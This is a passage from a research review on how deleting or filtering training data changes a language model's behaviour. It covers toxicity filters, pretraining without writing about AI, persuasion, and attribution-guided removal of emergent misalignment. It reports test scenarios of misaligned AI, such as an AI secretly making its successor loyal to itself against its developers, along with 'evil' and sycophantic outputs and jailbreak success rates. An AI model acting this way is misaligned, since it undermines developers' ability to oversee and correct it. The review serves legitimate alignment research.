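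Deleting a whole region might prevent the model from learning some rule, if the region contained nearly all the evidence for it. Deletion could also make unwanted behavior more common in the remaining data. Suppose the 10-million-document corpus has 6,000 passages in which someone accepts a refusal gracefully and 4,000 in which someone keeps pushing. The supporting region contains 3,500 of the graceful passages, mostly from negotiation forums, and 500 of the pushy ones. Deleting it leaves 2,500 graceful passages and 3,500 pushy ones, so a developer who was trying to remove manipulation has made pushing the more common response to a refusal in the corpus.

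It is unknown whether a model's manners would follow the majority in this way. Li and Sreedhar also tested public models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The smallest ones lost the pronoun rule most completely, while models with 410 million weights or more did not show the collapse. A large model may therefore keep rules that a tiny one loses, although rarer rules might still be at risk. The researchers could not predict how much support a rule needs to survive, so a developer cannot calculate a safe minimum. The developer also cannot count on repairing the damage later, because adding supporting sentences to the web text, at up to three times the density found in the stories, did not restore the pronoun rule in any run.

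### Behaviour that the deleted data had hidden

Removing training data to stop one unwanted output can cause another. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on text that contained email addresses, each of which appeared only once. They gave the trained model 25,000 prompts and collected the addresses it reproduced. They then deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the prompts. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first model had not. No further addresses appeared after four rounds of deletion and retraining.

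Random variation between training runs could also explain this, so Borkar and colleagues trained five new models as controls, without deleting anything, and gave them the same prompts. In all five comparisons, the models retrained after a deletion revealed more distinct addresses than the controls did. The same was true when they deleted a random 10% of the addresses instead of the ones the model had reproduced. Random variation therefore does not seem to explain the effect, although five comparisons on one kind of personal data are a fairly small test.

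The newly exposed addresses were already relatively easy for the original model to predict. Borkar and colleagues suggest that the model was close to reproducing them from the start, and that removing the more easily reproduced addresses exposed them. The original model did not output them, so the developer would not have found them by examining its outputs.

Removing the data behind one manipulative tactic could also make another more common. The probabilities that a model assigns to all possible continuations of a text add up to 1, so if one becomes less likely, others must become more likely. Suppose a user asks for a message that will get a customer to sign today, and the retrained model no longer invents a deadline. It might give an honest reason instead, or it might appeal to guilt, which the old model rarely did because it usually invented a deadline. A count of invented deadlines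 would be the same in both cases. This is speculative, but it is a reason to read the retrained model's answers to the original prompts instead of only counting how many contain an invented deadline.

### Topics that filtering can remove cleanly

*Deep Ignorance* provides the best evidence against expecting serious side effects. It filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest, and reported no observed degradation of unrelated capabilities.

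The result is especially reassuring because the filter was imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that its classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the hazardous material, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. It also reports that filtering removed over 8% of the training data. If the 44% figure held across the corpus, over 4% of the training data was harmless text that the filter deleted by mistake. The loss apparently did not show up in tests of unrelated capabilities.

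Rathi and Radford found similar results. After filtering, their 1.8-billion-weight models scored close to chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss on other science subjects or on subjects outside science. Token filtering did slightly lower biology scores. The side effects in these experiments were small and occurred in subjects close to the deleted topic.

Several features of medicine and biological threats probably make them easier to separate from the rest of the corpus than manipulation:

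- They have their own vocabulary. A classifier can recognise a passage about catheters or pathogens largely from its words, and few other subjects need those words. Manipulative messages consist of ordinary words like "today", "only" and "disappointed".
- They depend on specific facts, and a model that never reads the facts cannot easily work them out. Manipulation needs no such facts, so the developer would have to delete much more text to remove it, including more text that teaches other things.
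- The capabilities that the researchers wanted to keep did not need the deleted examples. Learning history does not require instructions for treating a blood clot. Learning to spot a scam probably does require seeing scams.

Rathi and Radford draw a similar distinction to explain why their filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, while earlier work found that toxicity filters make models worse at recognising toxic text. A filtered model only has to detect that medical words are unfamiliar, whereas toxic text uses words that the model has seen in other contexts. Manipulation resembles toxicity in this respect, so the clean removal of biological threats is weak evidence that manipulation could be removed as cleanly. *Removing toxic text and writing about AI: effects on social behaviour* covers toxicity filters.

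The developer also has to decide how much to delete. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Their narrow filter deleted only biology articles, and their broad one also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. A broad filter leaves less biology in the training data, but the model loses more knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

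The researchers compared both filters with a method that keeps the biology articles but lets those articles change only a reserved set of weights, which the researchers set to zero after training. At any given level of performance on other subjects, including those close to biology, this method removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It also slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. The filters may have done worse because they lost more wanted knowledge or because they missed more biology, and the comparison does not show which. Still, it suggests that deletion may not be the least damaging way to remove a capability, even for a topic with relatively clear boundaries.

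### What a set of tests can miss

A finding of no degradation covers only the capabilities tested, and only losses large enough for the tests to detect. The pronoun experiment is an extreme case. If Li and Sreedhar had tested only sentences with boys' names, the model would have scored 100% both before and after it lost the rule. The loss appeared only in sentences where the rule required the less common word. A fraud test has the same weakness if every scam in it is crude and every honest message is polite, because a model could pass by judging the tone. The developer would need to include polite scams and pushy but honest sales letters.

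A large loss in one subject may have little effect on an average score. If a test covers 40 subjects equally and the model loses 40 points in one, the average falls by one point. Rathi and Radford report one combined result for all subjects outside science. They deliberately defined medicine to exclude psychology, public health and childcare, so those subjects stayed in the corpus, but a loss in any one of them would barely change the combined score.

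Multiple-choice tests of knowledge also don't detect changes in how a model behaves. Document filtering caused no noticeable loss on the wanted subjects in those tests. Rathi and Radford then trained the filtered models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, though the problem was milder when they taught the models to refuse with a single marker instead of a sentence. The token-filtered model correctly refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model. In small models, however, token filtering made text about neurology harder to tell apart from text about infectious disease, while document filtering largely preserved that distinction.

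Some filtered models also gave fluent false answers to health questions. One attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. This would count as one more wrong answer on an exam and as a success in a test of whether the filter worked, but for someone asking for advice it is a new and possibly dangerous behaviour. A developer who removes text about manipulation should likewise check what the model does when a user asks whether a suspicious message is safe. Admitting uncertainty and confidently calling a scam harmless would both show that the model had lost some knowledge, but a user who believed the false answer could lose money.

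Finally, Rathi and Radford found that even the unfiltered versions of their smaller models were too weak for the multiple-choice tests to be informative. So a developer who tries out a deletion on a small model may see no loss of tact because that model had little to begin with, while the full-size model might lose a good deal.

To choose the tests, the developer could read a random sample of a few hundred documents from the supporting region and list what else each one might teach. This would not find every capability at risk, nor would it have predicted the newly exposed email addresses. But it would focus the testing on the capabilities most closely connected with the deleted text, where Rathi and Radford found the damage, while a standard set of unrelated tests mostly covers other capabilities.

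## Removing toxic text and writing about AI: effects on social behaviour

Researchers have removed toxic text and writing about AI from pretraining data, two large regions with an obvious link to social behaviour. They chose the documents with classifiers and word lists, not attribution scores, so the results can't test premises 1 to 3, which concern whether scores are accurate and can be added up. The results can still bear on premises 4 to 6, which concern what happens once a region is gone, however the developer found it.

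The selection method could still change the size of the effects. A toxicity classifier picks documents that contain abuse, while attribution picks documents that make a model more likely to write it. Those might include a calm newspaper report that quotes many insults.

### Filtering toxic text

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each, small even for 2023, on differently filtered corpora. The Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments, scored each document from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain profanity, insults, threats or attacks on someone's identity. The study tried five cut-offs, from 0.95, which removes only the most toxic documents, down to 0.3, as well as an inverse filter that removes the least toxic documents.

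They measured how often the models wrote toxic text by giving them prompts likely to draw out abuse and counting the continuations that Perspective rated as highly toxic. They measured recognition by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples from three datasets of offensive and inoffensive text, then testing it on new examples. Toxicity filtering made the models write less toxic text, but also made them worse at recognising it. The loss of recognition is more striking, because the models pretrained on filtered data did worse even after fine-tuning on the same labelled examples as the others. The drop in toxic writing is a little less certain. They used Perspective both to choose which documents to delete and to score the outputs, so any kind of abuse it misses would have been missed in both steps.

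Filtering also affected the models' ability to answer ordinary questions. The table compares toxicity filters with quality filters, which normally remove documents that don't resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The inverse quality filter removes the documents that most resemble those sources.

| Filter | Data kept | Average change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Light toxicity filter | 95% | −0.7 |
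| Heavy toxicity filter | 76% | −2.7 |
| Inverse toxicity filter | 92% | +1.7 |
| Light quality filter | 91% | +2.5 |
| Heavy quality filter | 73% | +1.2 |
| Inverse quality filter | 73% | −3.1 |

The heavy quality filter removed slightly more text than the toxicity filter and improved the scores, so having less data does not explain the damage from toxicity filtering. A likelier explanation is that the toxic documents were useful for other reasons. Highly toxic documents had better text quality than documents with low toxicity, and books were the most toxic source and among the best written.

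Quality filtering also had a side effect, making the models write more toxic text. A developer who scored documents only for their contribution to question answering would not have predicted this, and one who scored them only for toxicity would have missed the harm to question answering, so premise 5 fails in both directions. The researchers found that they could not predict a filter's effects from the measurable characteristics of the text it removed, so reading the supporting region is useful but cannot replace retraining.

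### Who the filters remove

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) examined the text that filters remove from pretraining data. They took five samples of about 100,000 English web pages each and looked for mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. They sorted these people by gender and by whether their background was Western or post-colonial, then ran the samples through seven filters that developers have used or could use.

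A word list used to build C4, a popular web corpus, removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A classifier used on another corpus removed 0.9% and 0.3%. Most of the filters aimed at harmful text removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, though the difference was negligible for Perspective. This is partly because the C4 list mostly catches sexual words. Among the Western women whose mentions were removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the unfiltered pages.

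These differences in removal rate have only a small effect on the corpus as a whole. Based on the figures for the C4 word list, women's share of all mentions would fall from about 21.5% to 21.2%. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not train any models, so it is unknown whether a change of this size affects how a model writes about women. The effect could be larger for a narrower subject, such as sexual health, if a word list removes much of the corpus's text about it.

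The filters also flagged different text as harmful. Of the sentences one classifier flagged, a second flagged only 35.8%. Quality filters, which developers sometimes expect to remove harmful text, left most of it in place. The one trained to rate Wikipedia highly kept about nine in ten of the sentences the other filters had flagged. "The toxic part of the corpus" therefore differs from filter to filter, and a side effect found with one may not occur with another. The same caution applies to a supporting region, which depends on the attribution method and on the sample of messages the developer chose as the target.

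### When toxic text makes a model easier to correct

The results so far describe the model at the end of pretraining, or after fine-tuning for a single test. Developers normally then train the model not to be abusive. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether toxic text in the pretraining data makes this training easier or harder.

Their hypothesis concerns how a network stores concepts. Researchers often find that a concept such as toxicity corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, so that moving the activity along that direction makes the output more or less toxic. A network usually has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

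$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Each $v$ is a direction of length 1, so $E_i$ lies between 0 and 1. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the network one unit away from toxicity also shifts some other concept by 0.8 units. That concept might be one the developer wants to leave alone, such as medical vocabulary.

The researchers tested the idea on a toy network with four dimensions that had to represent 12 features of artificial sequences. With 12 directions in four dimensions, the average entanglement can't be lower than 0.43. It was about 0.8 for features that were common in the training data. Rare features were more entangled, but adding more examples of them lowered their entanglement towards the average. If toxicity behaves the same way, a corpus with almost no toxic text would produce a model whose concept of toxicity is entangled with other concepts.

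To test this on language, they trained models with about a billion weights on C4, which is nearly free of toxic text, mixed with posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 the same and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models with different seeds for each mixture. Comparing a model trained with the 4chan posts to one trained without them also works as a leave-out experiment, although they describe it as adding toxic text.

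The pretrained models became better at detecting toxic text as the share of 4chan data increased. Their general knowledge hardly changed. On a broad exam, models trained on equal amounts of text scored between 31.2% (with no toxic data) and 32.8% (with 20% toxic data).

Li and colleagues then used probes, simple classifiers that try to tell toxic from harmless text based only on the activity of one attention head, a small component of the model. The probes' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained with none, but the 4chan model also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate. These heads matter most for steering, which shifts the activity of selected heads away from toxicity while the model generates text.

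The researchers steered 30 heads at three strengths. They also tried simply instructing the models to be respectful. The table gives the toxicity of the outputs, from 0 to 100, on two sets of prompts. It also gives the model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises if the treatment damages the model's general language ability.

| 4chan share | Treatment | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on web text |
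|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 0% | Instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Instruction | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 0% | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 0% | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

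A developer who left out the 4chan posts and tested the model on ToxiGen without steering would see toxicity fall from 49.5 to 41.4 and conclude that the removal had worked. With weak steering, the same removal raises toxicity from 16.3 to 36.3. Attribution scores computed on the pretrained model would at best predict the decrease without steering, but the public would use the steered model. Premise 6 is therefore doubtful even when the model's size and seed stay the same.

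With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan in the training data rose to 10%. Above 10%, toxicity started to increase, although it stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan. Li and colleagues expect the best share to vary with the size of the model and its training set, and they do not recommend a 25% share.

Strong steering also does more general damage to the model trained on 4chan than to the clean model, so the fairest comparison is between treatments with a similar loss on web text. Medium steering of the 4chan model gives a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean model gives 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts. The advantage of training on 4chan is clearest for light corrections.

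Ordinary training methods gave mixed results. After fine-tuning on good examples, the model with 10% 4chan scored 37.6 on ToxiGen, hardly better than the clean model's 39.3. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the model with 4chan scored 27.5 and the clean one 38.9. The researchers also attacked the models with prompts designed to break their safeguards. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model with 4chan and 46% against the clean one. With 200 prompts, this is a difference of 15 successes and could be chance.

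The scam reports in the developer's supporting region might give the model a distinct concept of manipulation that later training can act on, as 4chan text does for toxicity. Li and colleagues leave open whether their result extends beyond toxicity. That possibility is a reason for the developer to compare the two models after the usual safety training as well as before it.

### Removing writing about AI

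A corpus also contains much text about how AI systems behave, from technical papers on deceptive models to films about murderous robots. Some researchers worry that a model told to act as an AI assistant will imitate the behaviour this text describes. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each.

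The researchers used a list of terms to decide which documents to remove. Some terms, such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", were enough to exclude a document. Others counted only in combination, such as "robot" together with "dangerous". The list was deliberately broad, and it flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data. One excluded article was about a public discussion of military ethics, illustrated with a robot that finds land mines. The researchers replaced the excluded documents with extra copies of the remaining ones, so that the filtered model trained on the same amount of text.

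They also trained two models on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents about AI systems. In the documents added for one model, the AI systems behave badly, and in those added for the other, they face the same temptations and behave well. The added documents made up about 1% of the training data.

The researchers measured the results with 4,174 questions, which they wrote with the help of another model. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that it serves the AI's own ends against the wishes of the people responsible for it. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and must decide whether to make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current AI. The researchers based most of the questions on articles and interviews, and wrote synthetic documents about the same scenarios. The rest came from textbooks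 and had no matching documents, so the researchers used them to test whether the effects carried over to new situations.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives results after further training in following instructions and avoiding harm, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after further training |
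|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus well-behaved AI | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Filtering helped on both sets of questions, by 14 and 18 percentage points. This is good evidence that removing a region of training data can reduce an unwanted social behaviour. Some of the gain may come from the test format, because the unfiltered model tended to favour whichever answer came first more than the other models did. Tice and colleagues averaged over both answer orders, which pulls such a model's score towards 50%. A bias of the size they report for most prompts would explain only a few points of the gain. They trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between seeds.

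Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. One reason might be that the filtered model was trained on almost no text about AI in difficult situations, while the added documents often described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it. A developer worried about manipulation could add examples of a salesperson who could invent a deadline but decides not to, instead of deleting the sales letters. The added documents closely resembled the article questions, which probably helped, but the result on the textbook questions suggests that the model learned more than a set of answers.

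The results after further training, in the last column, complicate the case for filtering. Filtering's advantage on the article questions shrank from 14 points to 6, and the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI went from worst of the five to better than the filtered one. This resembles the 4chan result, and Tice and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that early exposure to a bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to target. But timing seems to matter a great deal. When they introduced the bad examples only in the last tenth of pretraining or later, the rate after further training was 42–43%, well above the unfiltered model's.

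### Side effects of removing or adding AI stories

Tice and colleagues tested the models on seven standard benchmarks after the further training. Filtering reduced the average score from 49% to 48%. The largest drop was five points, on a test of spelling and other operations on letters. So the filter did little harm to general performance, even though it also excluded many harmless documents.

Adding examples of good behaviour to the unfiltered corpus reduced the average score by two to four points, which the researchers consider minor. But when the examples were present throughout training, scores on easy science questions and on physical common sense each fell by 11 points. Adding the same documents to the filtered corpus left those two scores almost unchanged but lowered a mathematics score by 11 points. This inconsistency suggests that some of the drops are variation between training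 runs, but one run per model is not enough to check.

The filtered model also changed in a way its misalignment scores did not show. Before further training, the researchers gave the models a personality test about situations such as a user who wants to destroy a rival's business. The filtered model chose answers associated with manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy more often than the unfiltered one did. They think this reflects ignorance more than malice, since a model trained on little text about AI systems may not have learned how one should respond, and its answers move closer to random guessing. That is plausible, but random guessing would also produce misaligned choices half the time on the misalignment questions, and there the filtered model moved further from 50%. Further training removed most of the personality differences, but the third condition for a safe removal is meant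 to catch unexpected changes like this one, which would have mattered to anyone using the pretrained model directly.

The effects on misalignment survived some kinds of additional training but not others. Fine-tuning on more than 700 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions left each model's misalignment rate roughly unchanged. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful medical, financial or sporting advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on filtered text and the one trained with added good examples.

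### Persuasion

Persuasion is closer to the developer's problem than toxicity is, but no one appears to have published an experiment that trains a model without persuasive text and measures what it loses. The nearest evidence comes from adding such text to finished models.

*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion weights, on examples of harmless persuasion made it more likely to try to persuade people without being asked. The rate of attempts rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories. It also rose from 0% to 4% on plainly harmful claims, although the fine-tuning data contained nothing harmful.

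This bears on premise 4, because if harmless persuasion can teach a model to argue for conspiracy theories, deleting the pushy sales letters may not be enough while honest advertisements, charity appeals and newspaper editorials remain in the corpus. The experiment does not establish that. The model had already been trained on an enormous amount of text of many kinds, and the fine-tuning may only have made it more likely to use abilities it already had. The experiment also counted attempts to persuade, whether or not they would have convinced anyone.

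In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), supervised training on persuasive examples increased a misaligned model's effect on human readers' attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations, a modest amount. Further preference training had no detectable additional effect. The study was not preregistered, so it needs repeating. Taken at face value, it suggests that examples of persuasion make a model better at persuading as well as more willing to do it. But as in the toy case where either of two regions is enough, a developer can't infer from the gain from adding text how much a model would lose without it.

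### Reasoning about other minds

In 2025, researchers still listed the corresponding leave-out experiment for reasoning about other people's beliefs (theory of mind) as future work. There is some evidence about what this reasoning shares with other social skills. In addition to the correlation across 48 models, Tsvilodub and colleagues tested 20 models by switching off parts of them.

To find the relevant units, the researchers compared a model's internal activity on pairs of similar stories. In one type, a man leaves his keys in a bowl, someone moves them while he is out, and the question is where he will look. In the control type, a printed bus timetable goes out of date, and the question is what the timetable shows. Both involve outdated information, but only the first involves a mistaken belief. The researchers selected the units whose activity differed most between the two types, at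 most 1% of the total, and set their output to zero. They repeated this with other kinds of stories, including economic games and moral decisions. For comparison, they switched off an equal number of units that responded least to the difference.

Switching off the selected units lowered accuracy on tasks about other minds and on tasks about implied meaning, such as irony and hints. Accuracy on both fell more than it did when the comparison units were switched off, and there was no clear loss on two tests of general language ability. We would expect this if the two social skills share mechanisms.

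The evidence is only suggestive. The extra harm compared with the control was small, roughly a quarter of the total drop if the two reported estimates are on the same scale. The researchers had predicted that implied meaning would suffer more than general language, but the difference was too uncertain to confirm this. Units selected with stories about irony and deceit should have been especially relevant but did not have the expected effect. Switching off the belief units also harmed the models' ability to keep track of objects, so the shared machinery may have more to do with following a changing situation than with understanding people.

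Suppose that exploiting people's false beliefs and being tactful depend on some of the same components in a model, and that stories about mistaken beliefs and examples of tactful conversation both help to build those components. A developer deletes the stories to remove the ability to exploit false beliefs. If the conversations are enough to build the components, the model still learns to reason about beliefs, and the removal fails. If they are not enough, the model loses that ability and probably some of its tact. The more the two skills depend on the same components, the less likely the model is to lose one and keep the other.

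But switching off units in a finished model differs from removing data before training. The rest of the finished model depends on those units and isn't retrained to work without them. A model trained without the stories can build the same ability from other text, perhaps with different units. So if switching off units damages both skills, that doesn't show that deleting the data would. Even if the two skills share no units, deleting data could still damage both, because a single document, such as a scam report, can teach two skills that the model stores in separate places.

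## Cases where removal guided by attribution worked

Several research teams have used attribution to choose which fine-tuning data to delete, then retrained a model without that data and greatly reduced an unwanted behaviour. These results are the strongest argument for inferring from attribution that a removal is safe.

### A fault in OLMo 2's preference data

Preference training shows a model two answers to the same prompt and adjusts its weights to favour the better one. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied this stage in OLMo 2, an open language model whose developers published the 378,341 pairs of answers they used. The developers collected the answers from 20 other models and used GPT-4o to grade them. For each prompt, they labelled the answer with the highest grade as accepted and another, chosen at random, as rejected.

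Before preference training, the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model almost never complied with harmful requests. Afterwards, it sometimes complied when the request ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 answers to each of 120 such requests and found 7.63% of them harmful. Nobody had planted this fault, so it is a more realistic test case than most.

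To find the source of the fault, they ran both answers in each pair through the model as it was before preference training. They averaged the internal activity at one layer over each answer, then subtracted the rejected answer's average from the accepted one's to get the direction in which the pair pushes the model. They computed the same difference between harmful and harmless answers to 150 prompts that triggered the fault, and averaged these differences into one "probing vector". A pair's attribution score is the similarity between its direction and this vector. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method LESS.

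They then deleted the top-ranked pairs and repeated the preference training from the same starting point. The table shows the share of harmful answers afterwards.

| Method used to choose the deletions | 3,000 pairs | 12,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| Probing vector | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
| LESS | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| Judge model rating toxicity | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |

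Deleting the 30,000 pairs closest to the probing vector, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63%, while deleting 30,000 random pairs reduced them by 13%. Scores on mathematics and following instructions did not fall. The model refused 9.2% of harmless requests, up from 6.8%, but the difference is within the margin of error.

In many of the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused it. Xiao and Aranguri therefore also tried swapping the labels instead of deleting the pairs. Swapping the labels on 30,000 top-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%, to 1.66%. It also lowered the mathematics score from 72.5% to 68.2% and raised refusals of harmless requests to 11.2%. Swapping the labels on random pairs had almost the same side effects, so they probably came from reversing so many preferences, not from the choice of pairs.

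The largest reduction in harmful answers came from deleting all pairs that contained an answer from any of four models. Xiao and Aranguri chose the four whose answers were most over-represented among the accepted answers in the top 3,000 pairs. The deletion reduced harmful answers by 85%, to 1.17%, when they used a variant of their method that compares each pair with the 150 directions separately. The mathematics score, the only capability they report for this test, did not fall.

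The deletion was also much bigger. The four models had written 92,622 of the accepted answers, so deleting their data removed at least 24% of the pairs. The judge model's rankings identified four entirely different sources, and deleting those reduced harmful answers to 3.03%. Without a run that deletes four random sources, it is hard to know how much the choice of sources mattered.

LESS did worse when it deleted more pairs. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient methods measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for pairs less similar to the target. If so, premise 2, the step from a small change to full deletion, fails here. Some of the drop may be chance, since random deletion results also varied by 1.5 points.

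### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow area, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tried to find the examples responsible by giving influence functions a different target. Instead of the probability of a particular text, Concept Influence uses

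$$f_v(\theta)=v^{\top}a(x;\theta)$$

where $a$ is the model's internal activity on a prompt $x$, and $v$ is the direction in that activity that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". The rest of the formula, including the inverse Hessian, stays the same.

The new target helps because a bad answer also contains content unrelated to what makes it bad. One answer recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions traced it mainly to material about generic subjects such as legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence traced it to material about conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression.

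Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on four datasets: misaligned opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and faulty mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They deleted the examples that attribution scored highest, retrained, and had a judge model rate the answers for evil and sycophancy. Deletion substantially reduced both traits, and the Concept Influence method did better than ordinary influence functions across the datasets. A method 20 times faster, which only measures how strongly an example activates the trait's direction, often did nearly as well. But it sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics, where the examples looked nothing like evil conversation.

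They also retrained models on only the top-scoring 10–20% of the examples, which could make them substantially more evil than training on the whole mixture did. With insecure code, the evil score rose from about 1 out of 100 to about 10. This may be partly because the selection left out the harmless half of the data, which would otherwise have diluted the bad examples.

The problem was smaller in a test on ordinary data. Fine-tuning a base model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, raised its conversation score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the fast method rated safest produced the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8. That is a good result, although training on less data, however it was chosen, might also have kept the evil score closer to the original 0.5.

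In July 2026, Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reported another success, along with the failures its title refers to. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, deleted half of the mixture by several methods and retrained.

| Method used to choose the deletions | Bad examples deleted | Misaligned answers afterwards |
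|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Comparison of internal activity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge model reading each example | 5,837 | 0% |

Filtering with EK-FAC removed more of the bad examples than filtering by comparing internal activity, but it left twice as much misalignment. If this difference isn't due to chance, some bad examples contribute more to misalignment than others. Simply having a model read the documents and rate them worked best.

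### Unequal examples

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether bad examples differ in their effects. Each dataset consisted entirely of wrong or unsafe advice, with 5,900 examples about cars, careers or education. Of these studies, theirs has the most careful design, because they retrained the model 12 times for each deletion, with different initial weights and data orders.

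OLMo 3, a newer model in the same family, gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time after fine-tuning on all the career advice. Deleting a random 20% of the examples hardly changed this rate. Deleting the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and deleting the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues divided the examples into ten groups by score and trained on one group at a time, higher-scoring groups generally produced more misalignment.

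This is strong evidence that influence scores can rank examples by their real effects. But deleting the top 20% failed as a remedy, because the model still gave bad answers 40% of the time. The low-scoring examples were also enough to misalign it. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it, so deleting the other 95% would not have reduced misalignment. Premise 4, that the remaining data do not supply the same behaviour, is clearly false in this case.

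The most influential examples also differed between models. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75–0.85. Between different models, correlations were mostly 0.3–0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Deleting examples by another model's scores generally worked less well than deleting them by OLMo 3's own. A developer who computes scores on one model and trains a different one may therefore delete the wrong examples.

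Paulo and colleagues could not find out why some examples matter more. High-scoring advice tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by such qualities changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence did. They also say that one cannot tell from the scores how different kinds of examples interact. A developer would need to know both why some examples matter more and how they interact to predict what happens when the documents come from a different region.

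### When deletion does little

The datasets in the emergent misalignment experiments consisted almost entirely of problematic examples and harmless filler. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, instead used a general fine-tuning set of 64,000 examples. Their main target was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They used EK-FAC to rank the examples for each of four models with one to seven billion weights, then took 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) from each end of the ranking.

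They then retrained after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting their answers as either refusals or compliant responses. Deletion and extra weight had weak, inconsistent effects on abstention, sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the number of deleted examples to 800 or 3,200 did not produce a consistent trend. Rewriting had much larger effects in the intended direction, and they grew with the number of examples. In the largest model, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 47% to 60% or 63%, depending on which end of the ranking they rewrote. Rewriting random examples raised it to only 50%.

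Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests. The table gives the largest model's safety score on WildJailbreak, a test that includes disguised harmful requests. The score was 79.2 with the data unchanged.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Ranked as strengthening refusal | Ranked as weakening refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 78.4 | 78.4 | 76.3 |
| Given double weight | 77.9 | 78.4 | 79.3 |
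| Rewritten to refuse | 88.0 | 83.1 | 79.5 |
| Rewritten to comply | 33.4 | 47.1 | 34.6 |

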